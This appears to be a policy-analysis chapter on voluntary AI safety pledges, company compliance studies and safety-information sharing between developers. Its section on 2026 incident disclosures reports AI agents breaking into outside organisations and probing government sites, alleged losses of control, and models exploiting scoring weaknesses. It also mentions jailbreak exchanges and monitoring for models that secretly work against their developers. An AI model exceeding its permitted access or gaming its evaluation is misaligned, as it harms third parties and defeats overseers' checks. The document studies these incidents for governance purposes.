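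What a signatory must do depends on the pledge's wording. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in the commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. These covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model without the commitments applying to it. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

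A pledge also needs a deadline, or a company can always say it is still working to fulfill it. Someone must report on progress, preferably to a body that can act on the report, and a company that breaks its pledge should face consequences. Most AI pledges lack at least two of these features.

| Pledge | Who joined | Main duties | Deadline | Who reports | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
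| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | None | Companies, with no schedule | No penalty |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | No formal signatories; 20 organisations reported in the first round | 11 actions on risk, security and transparency | None | Companies answer an OECD questionnaire | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A safety framework with limits on severe risk | February 2025 | Companies | No penalty |
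| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies | Testing, data security, safety of open models | None | Companies | No formal penalty, but a ministry backs the pledge |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | About two dozen companies at first | Detailed duties on documentation, copyright and severe risk | Set by the AI Act | Companies, to the EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None at first; dates added in December | Staff and auditors, to each company's board | No penalty |

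The G7 code is the loosest of these. Wang and colleagues note that companies signed some national pledges but have not signed this code. Since 2025, companies have been able to describe how they apply it in a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them, so readers can compare little more than what companies choose to write about themselves.

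The Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul commitments, which Singer thinks directly inspired them, and some passages match word for word. DeepSeek and 16 other companies promised to test their models for severe dangers and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. They went further than the Seoul signatories on data security and open models, but did not promise to define red lines for dangerous capabilities. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show its support for AI. The similar wording is encouraging, but a Western developer worried about a Chinese rival's speed gets little information about that speed from a promise to test models.

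Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code, but the AI Act already obliges them to document their general-purpose models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce severe risks. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet these duties, and those that don't sign must convince the AI Office by other means. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's duties up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

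The code is also much more specific than the other texts. For example, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. An outsider who knew the dates could tell whether the company had complied, which is rarely possible with a promise like the one in the 2023 White House text to "advance AI safety research".

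### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep a joint pledge. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to:

- test their models for dangers, partly with outside help;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated images and sound;
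- publish their models' capabilities and limits;
- research risks to society;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The researchers divided these eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on weights, for instance, became three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company received a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

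Scoring 16 companies required 480 judgements. Two researchers made each one independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this rate substantial agreement, but companies earned slightly more than half of all points, so two people scoring at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

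The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent, while Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, whereas the others had all signed more than 15 months before it.

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten. Early signatories also scored higher than later ones, but six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Forum members by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, less than the average for companies that signed that September. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft after signing, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of signing early. The Forum's members are also among the largest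 and best-resourced developers, and the study's results do not show how much of the difference is due to membership and how much to size.

#### The weakest area

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it lists fit only the lower figure. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats. The second-lowest score, 34.4 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is more surprising, because a company gains nothing by keeping such a reward secret.

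Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92.2 percent. Half of them did not make models that produce either, and many of those got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models still averaged 83.9 percent.

#### What the scores leave out

The study measures what companies disclosed, but they had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get no points for protecting its weights. Withholding some details is sensible, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have published more without much danger.

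The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. All indicators also count equally, so joining a consortium earns as much credit as restricting access to model weights.

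The scores do not show whether the pledge changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. All 16 published their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did to meet each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. Readers would still have to trust a company's account of what it would have done without the pledge, but they could check what it did.

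### Missed deadlines and late documents after Seoul

The Seoul commitments improved on the White House ones by specifying a document and a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the point at which a severe risk from the signatory's models would become intolerable. Each signatory also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

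By late 2025, METR had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had joined. The eight without one included Mistral, Samsung, IBM and Zhipu. Some of the eight, such as Inflection, no longer competed at the frontier, but the commitments made no exception for such companies. The pledge had no penalty, so companies that missed the deadline faced little more than criticism.

A company could also meet the deadline in form only. xAI published a draft during the Paris summit, but it covered only future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. In May, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that xAI had missed this second deadline. xAI published the final version in August.

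*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have reached 52 percent. Few companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove a breach. But without a stated limit, it is hard to see how a company could find that it had exceeded one, which weakens the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

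The best-known dispute concerns documentation. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they applied their commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. In a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had called the first release experimental and regarded the card as due when the model became generally available.

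The parliamentarians were right that documentation is most useful before people start using a model. But the Seoul text set no date for publishing it, so Google could be late by any reasonable standard without clearly breaking the pledge. OpenAI made a similar argument that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not a frontier model. In both cases, the company itself decided whether its promise covered the product.

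### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

The Accord fits on one page. According to the extracts in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what people intend) during training and use. It must pay particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team must check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults. An independent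 outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

The promise that models will not hack is the strictest part because it concerns a result. A company fails to keep it if its model breaks into someone else's system, however good the company's procedures were. The victim may also notice the break-in and report it. Outsiders exposed, or could have exposed, several of the summer's incidents this way.

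The audit is weaker than it sounds. Auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. A company with modest controls that work as designed could pass, while one with more ambitious controls that fall short could fail. There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditors report to the company's board, and the company does not have to publish their findings.

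Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the companies did not promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could come to, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

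#### What the signatories have done since

On 3 December, the six companies met members of Trump's AI task force and agreed on the timetable reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

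*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the meeting added "heft" to the Accord. The meeting did make the Accord easier to check, since from January outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is. But the deadlines mostly concern whether a team, an auditor or a committee exists, not how good it is. They also suggest that some signatories had little in place two months after signing, because a company with working controls would not need to announce a process for introducing them.

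OpenAI has disclosed the most about its outside assessors. It has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and wrote that this work supports its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Apollo will study whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model that secretly worked against the company. Both tasks are close to the audit the Accord describes. Goodfire will help OpenAI's own researchers find faults during training, which is useful but closer to a research partnership. OpenAI had already promised in September to match Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators, and it was under further pressure from California, which had just sued it over 80 incidents of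 alleged loss of control. The Accord may therefore have had little influence on these agreements.

The most important thing missing is a shared standard for the auditors to apply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The regular meetings under the Accord could serve the same purpose, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that they may raise concerns under competition law.

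### Cheap promises and costly ones

A company will keep a promise if doing so costs less than the expected loss from breaking it. That expected loss is the chance that outsiders can prove the breach, multiplied by the business and goodwill the company would then lose. If a proven breach would cost it $50 million and outsiders could prove one breach in five, the company will keep promises that cost less than $10 million. It would probably break a promise to delay a major model, since a delay usually costs far more than that.

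Vague wording lowers c by letting a company choose the least demanding action that plausibly satisfies the promise, and it lowers p by making a breach harder to prove. Companies can therefore claim to have kept most of their vague promises, but such claims are weak evidence that they changed their conduct.

Wang and colleagues used four indicators for the 2023 commitment on sharing information, and fewer companies met the more demanding ones. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Nine shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, by giving its AI safety institute access to their models.

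The same study provides less clear evidence about vagueness. Only Google and Inflection received the point for "empowering" their trust and safety teams, and no company received one for helping citizens understand AI, though both duties are very vague. The researchers had to decide what would count, and they required evidence that a team had resources or authority. The companies might well have claimed success under a looser reading. So the evidence supports the claim that companies more often keep promises that take few resources than those that take many, while vagueness mainly makes it harder to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

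Companies and governments can also remove a demanding requirement before it takes effect. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines powerful models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access, but the final order asks for only a month. The shorter period is easier for developers to accept, but it leaves the government a third of the time to find problems. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would do anyway. If every AI company keeps a pledge, it may be for the same reason.

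### Why a weak pledge can still matter

Lawmakers can use a pledge as a starting text, and the companies that signed it have already called its duties reasonable. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of a Chinese industry alliance made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. According to Singer, these became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The same alliance and a think tank under the industry ministry led the commitments of December 2024, so Chinese signatories have reason to treat them as a sign of future regulation. In the United States, the Accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps", though only "over time".

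Lawmakers can also make companies liable for breaking their own promises. Under California's SB 53, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer that fails to follow its published safety framework. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks when no American law required them, and those covered by the California law can now be penalized for breaking them. However, $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a model.

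Even without a new law, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers with false promises, and it has often done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. Baker Botts notes that the Commission is already investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised an independent audit but never had one could face a similar case. Vague wording offers protection here too, because the Commission would have to show that the claim was misleading.

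Customers could write a developer's pledge into their contracts. A bank that buys access to a model could require yearly proof that the developer's auditor had completed an assessment, with a right to cancel if it had not. This would let customers with a direct interest in the promise enforce it, at least if they are large enough to negotiate such terms.

Pledges help critics most directly. The parliamentarians who accused Google could quote a text that Google had signed, and Wang and colleagues could score the companies on the White House commitments. A pledge can also outlast a binding rule. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments remained in place. Lasting commitments reassure rivals only if someone keeps checking whether companies follow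 them.

### Do pledges delay regulation?

Opponents of voluntary pledges argue that the pledges do harm by making laws seem unnecessary. Wang and colleagues raise part of this concern, writing that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action. A government that wants to avoid regulating can point to the pledge, and a legislator with limited time may turn to other issues.

Whether a pledge is worth such a delay depends on how much harm it prevents and how soon the law would otherwise have taken effect. Suppose a law would prevent ten units of harm a year and would take effect in two years, while a pledge prevents two units a year until then. If the pledge delays the law by six months, it prevents five units of harm over two and a half years, but the delay allows five. Any longer delay makes the pledge a net harm. If the pledge prevents only one unit a year, a delay of just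 under three months cancels its benefit. If the law were eight years away, the stronger pledge could delay it by two years before doing net harm.

The Accord partly fits the opponents' account. The administration presented it as an alternative to legislation, and Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. But the administration had already rejected calls for sweeping federal laws in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", so the Accord may not have delayed any law.

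Other laws have continued to advance. In the month after the signing, California adopted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring. Biden issued his executive order three months after the 2023 commitments, and the EU passed its AI Act in 2024 despite the G7 code. The pledges may still have weakened or delayed these laws. Governments that intend to regulate are also more likely to ask for a pledge in the meantime, which would hide any delay.

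The companies' lobbying may be more informative than the dates of laws. Dario Amodei signed the Accord and has since argued for a legal mandate, so Anthropic, at least, does not treat the pledge as a substitute for law. If another signatory cited the Accord as a reason to reject the FRONTIER Act, that would be much better evidence for the pledge's opponents than the lack of a federal law.

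## Sharing safety information between competitors

AI developers should find it easier to share safety information than to slow down, because telling a rival about a flaw takes much less time than delaying a model. Sharing can still fail because the developer that discloses a flaw is embarrassed, while others benefit from the warning. A company must also notice a problem before it can warn anyone, and several developers failed to notice problems in 2026.

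### What developers can tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange to which every party contributes, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Near misses and early warnings often don't meet that definition, so the brief recommends sharing them voluntarily.

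| Information | What a rival can do with it | Why a company might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) | Test its own models for the same flaw and repair them | The flaw is embarrassing, and dangerous if the details leak |
| Misuse patterns, such as the methods of a criminal group | Recognise the same users when they arrive | It may expose customers' data or the company's monitoring |
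| Test methods | Look for dangers it had overlooked | Good tests are expensive, and rivals get them free |
| Incident reports | Check whether the same thing has happened to it | Victims may sue, regulators may act and customers may leave |
| Dangerous capabilities | Prepare safeguards before its own models reach them | Rivals learn how far ahead the company is |

Developers do not gain equally from sharing safety information. Suppose a large developer has a 60 percent chance of finding a flaw within a month, and a small one has a 10 percent chance. If they search independently and share what they find, each has a 64 percent chance of knowing about the flaw by the month's end. The small developer gains 54 percentage points and the large one gains 4. The large developer may still want to share, because a serious accident at the small one would hurt both.

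The Forum's brief acknowledges that companies share less when they fear that sharing will lead to regulatory penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. It also warns that if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report, "organizations will rationally limit what they share".

A dispute in June 2026 gave developers another reason for caution. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access 18 days later, after reaching an agreement with the government. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) blames the confusion partly on obstacles to sharing information, which left the two sides without agreed facts. Better sharing might have shortened the dispute, but a developer that saw a rival forced to withdraw its best product over one jailbreak could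 reasonably decide to tell officials less about jailbreaks of its own models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Each member appoints one director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, four of whom have job titles in policy or external affairs. The founders planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The current account of its governance, in *Our mission*, mentions only an executive director and a board of members' representatives.

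The Forum is small. Its members paid $2 million in fees in its first financial year and $3 million in its second, which is $500,000 per member in both years if only the four founders paid in the first. Its first tax filing, copied on Siviq, a website that republishes such records, shows spending of just over $1 million, about a fifth of it on legal fees. Its executive director was its only employee until March 2024. The Forum therefore depends heavily on what its members' staff choose to share.

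Some of the Forum's work on test methods is public. The Forum manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme paid for by its founding members and philanthropists. One grant supported a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it to judge whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work.

#### The 2025 agreement

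In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about AI risks. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. The agreement allows members to share this information, but the Forum does not describe any duty to do so.

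In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It said the exchange had helped it develop guidance and test data on requests with both harmless and dangerous uses. In a brief published in May, the Forum credited the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of items shared, names the members that contributed them, or describes a flaw that one member repaired after a warning from another. The Forum has good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret, but this doesn't explain why it gives no totals.

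Outside testing suggests that good defences had not spread to every Forum member. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported no broadly effective jailbreaks for recent Anthropic and OpenAI models, but hundreds for models from Google and SpaceXAI. Google belongs to the Forum, and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, considers the weaknesses preventable with existing methods. However, the Google model dated from early 2026 and the Anthropic one from June, so the gap may partly reflect their age. The tests also don't show whether Google failed to act on a warning or never received one.

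The Forum's membership also limits the agreement. To join, a company must have a record of safety work and develop frontier models, which the Forum defines as models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Several Chinese developers would probably meet the frontier standard, since open models trail closed ones by only a few months, but they are not members, and neither is SpaceXAI. In February the Forum was planning to try sharing safety information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this.

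#### Warnings about model copying

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help each other detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers, against the rival's terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude, and Google had reported more such attempts without naming anyone, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Sharing warnings helps all three companies because a copier blocked by one can move to another.

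Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can use it freely if its maker releases it openly. He is right about the danger, but the companies also have a commercial motive to prevent copying. US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). The companies would therefore want to share these warnings even if they cared nothing for safety. Their cooperation shows that competitors can run a confidential channel together, but it is weak evidence that a member would use it to admit its own mistake.

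### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary developer API and relaxed some external safeguards so they would not interfere with the tests.

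Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI tested how well Claude models handled conflicting instructions and resisted jailbreaks, and whether they invented facts or schemed against their users. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On some factual tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

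A rival's tests can find problems that a developer's own tests miss, especially if the developer has repeatedly adjusted its models to do well on its own tests. Anthropic's findings are also more credible because some of them favoured a competitor. But both companies tested only models that were already on sale, so the exercise came too late to stop a faulty release. It was probably easier to arrange because it revealed little about either company's unreleased work.

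The exchange took place during a commercial dispute. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude around the start of August 2025, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Competitors can evidently continue to cooperate on safety during such a dispute, but neither company appears to have published a second round of evaluations. OpenAI's later agreements are with independent assessors, who can receive source code and training data, according to ITPro. OpenAI would be unlikely to give either to Anthropic.

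### The incident disclosures of 2026

In the weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, several companies and a government institute disclosed incidents of their own.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An attack on its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own agents had carried out the attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
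| Early August | UK AI Security Institute | Models from both companies had targeted real people and organisations |
| Early September | Anthropic | A fourth incident |
| Late September | OpenAI | Its agents had probed US government websites during the summer |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only after the victim had gone public. According to its technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so it acted quickly once it knew. But Hugging Face was already investigating, and OpenAI had reason to expect that someone else would identify it as the source. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI would do about an incident that no outsider had noticed.

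Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence for voluntary reporting. The company discovered the break-ins itself, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026), and it did not name the three organisations. Anthropic may have had motives besides openness. OpenAI's admission nine days earlier had made a second admission less embarrassing, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes concealing a serious incident legally risky.

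The faulty tests at Anthropic dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If Anthropic had noticed the problem then and warned the other Forum members, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments before July. Both companies had signed the sharing agreement more than a year earlier, but Anthropic did not know about the problem and so could not report it. OpenAI had also missed its own warning signs. Better monitoring might have done more to prevent the July attack than a greater willingness to share.

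Later disclosures were also slow or came from outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported the British institute's finding of "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by both companies' models. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's fourth incident. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had taken weeks or months to disclose its agents' activity on US government sites.

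The similar break-ins by Meta's and Google's models support voluntary reporting only if the companies found and announced them before a victim or journalist forced disclosure. The fact that the break-ins eventually became public does not show whether this happened.

California's lawsuit over 80 alleged losses of control at OpenAI suggests that the public may know of only a small share of such incidents. If only a quarter of the 80 contained a useful lesson for other developers, OpenAI would have had 20 lessons to share. But the number of incidents depends on what counts as a loss of control. Developers have no common definition, so outsiders can't compare OpenAI's record with Anthropic's or Google's.

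Mandatory reporting would not have covered all of these cases. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control generally qualifies only if it causes death or injury. Some deception by a model against its developer also qualifies. A break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside both categories, and other developers may then learn of it only if the company volunteers the information.

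#### Plans for a wider exchange

On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations convened by Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Members would confidentially report incidents and near misses, notify the organisations affected, and analyse the causes together. Under the draft, the exchange would be governed independently so that no single company could control the findings. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. Admitting a near miss is less risky for a company than admitting a break-in, but the company has less reason to investigate a near miss.

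In November, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among seven companies that joined a French appeal for safer AI. They promised to provide information about known risks, and a public directory would include non-sensitive test results, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement set no timetable or penalties. Because the promise covers only known risks, a developer could keep it by looking for risks less carefully, unless someone decides which risks the company should have known about.

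### Information about safety and information about progress

Reporting a jailbreak reveals little about a developer's lead. If a developer reports that its new model can plan a complex cyberattack, its rivals have time to prepare defences, but they also learn that such a model exists. That knowledge can push developers to move faster if they have no agreement about pace, though it may reassure those that have one.

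The Forum's wording reflects this difficulty. In its 2025 announcement, the Forum said that members would share "capability advances", which could include almost any progress. Its later documents use a narrower phrase, "capabilities of concern", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. That still includes a model's ability to act autonomously, and a model that can work alone for days is commercially valuable as well as dangerous.

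The limits on how members may use shared information offer only partial protection. A manager who learns that a rival's model can automate research may follow every written rule and still remember it when deciding how many chips to use in the next training run.

Developers can reduce this problem by sharing a test and the safeguards that worked, while withholding their model's score and the date of the result. In March 2025 the Forum suggested three levels of access to the results of biological safety tests, with some information for the public, some for trusted experts and some for the developer alone. It suggested these levels to balance openness against the danger of helping someone make a weapon, but companies could also use them to protect commercial information.

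Outsiders need to know what kind of information rivals are exchanging. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, revealed in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks, but gave no details. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, feared that the leading companies' calls for safety would let them set the rules for everyone else. He would have little reason to worry if they discussed security flaws, but more if they discussed release dates, which could also break competition law.

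### How to tell whether sharing works

The most direct evidence that the channel is helping would be faster repairs. The Forum could publish the median number of days between one member's report of a flaw and the last affected member's repair, without naming any company or describing the flaw. If the median fell from 60 days one year to 20 the next, the channel would probably be helping.

Fewer repeated failures would be stronger evidence that members are learning from each other, but a simple count of incidents could mislead. Members might report 10 incidents one year and 30 the next because they had started looking harder, while the number that repeated a known mistake fell from 5 to 3. The Forum would need to publish both the total and the number of repeats.

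Counts of jailbreaks also need a common measure of severity. Anthropic drafted a scale with partners that had early access to Mythos, and described it in its account of Fable 5's safeguards after restoring that model. The Frontier Model Forum has since released its own scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

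The Forum plans to check whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. But the first score compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already get elsewhere, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains. The same jailbreak could therefore score lower in 2028 than in 2026 if other tools improve, so fewer severe ratings would not prove that safeguards were better.

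Independent tests could help fill this gap. On 1 December the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI hazards. One of its tests measures how often a model exploits a weakness in how its work is scored instead of completing the task. Five recent Anthropic and OpenAI models did this in 0.7 to 9.5 percent of cases. OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to do something similar when they attacked Hugging Face.

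If these rates fell over the next year, sharing might be the cause, or each company might have solved the problem alone. Comparing members with non-members would help separate these explanations. Once members had fixed a set of flaws, the Forum could reveal which ones it had circulated. If members' models had improved faster than SpaceXAI's on those flaws, but no faster on others, the Forum could reasonably claim some of the credit.

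## Agreements to pause or slow down together

Two developers that share every jailbreak they find can still race to build the next model. To slow the race, each must limit what it builds or how fast it builds, and have reason to believe that the other is doing the same. People have proposed such agreements since at least 2018, but by early December 2026 no group of frontier developers had announced a joint limit on speed.

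### Helping the leader instead of racing it

OpenAI made one of the earliest proposals in its April 2018 charter, where it promised to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a developer that has compatible values and is likely to win would end a race without anyone negotiating a speed, because a leader has less reason to hurry once its closest rival has dropped out. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor met both conditions, and it has strong commercial reasons to decide otherwise. The promise also requires a clear leader, and the top American developers are so close together in 2026 that each can reasonably believe it will be the one to succeed.

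A leading developer can also promise to pause and use its lead for safety work once the danger is great enough, though the pause can last only as long as the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* notes that this needs no agreement with other developers, and lists OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind among the companies that have promised it, "with varying levels of believability".

### A pause that begins with a failed test

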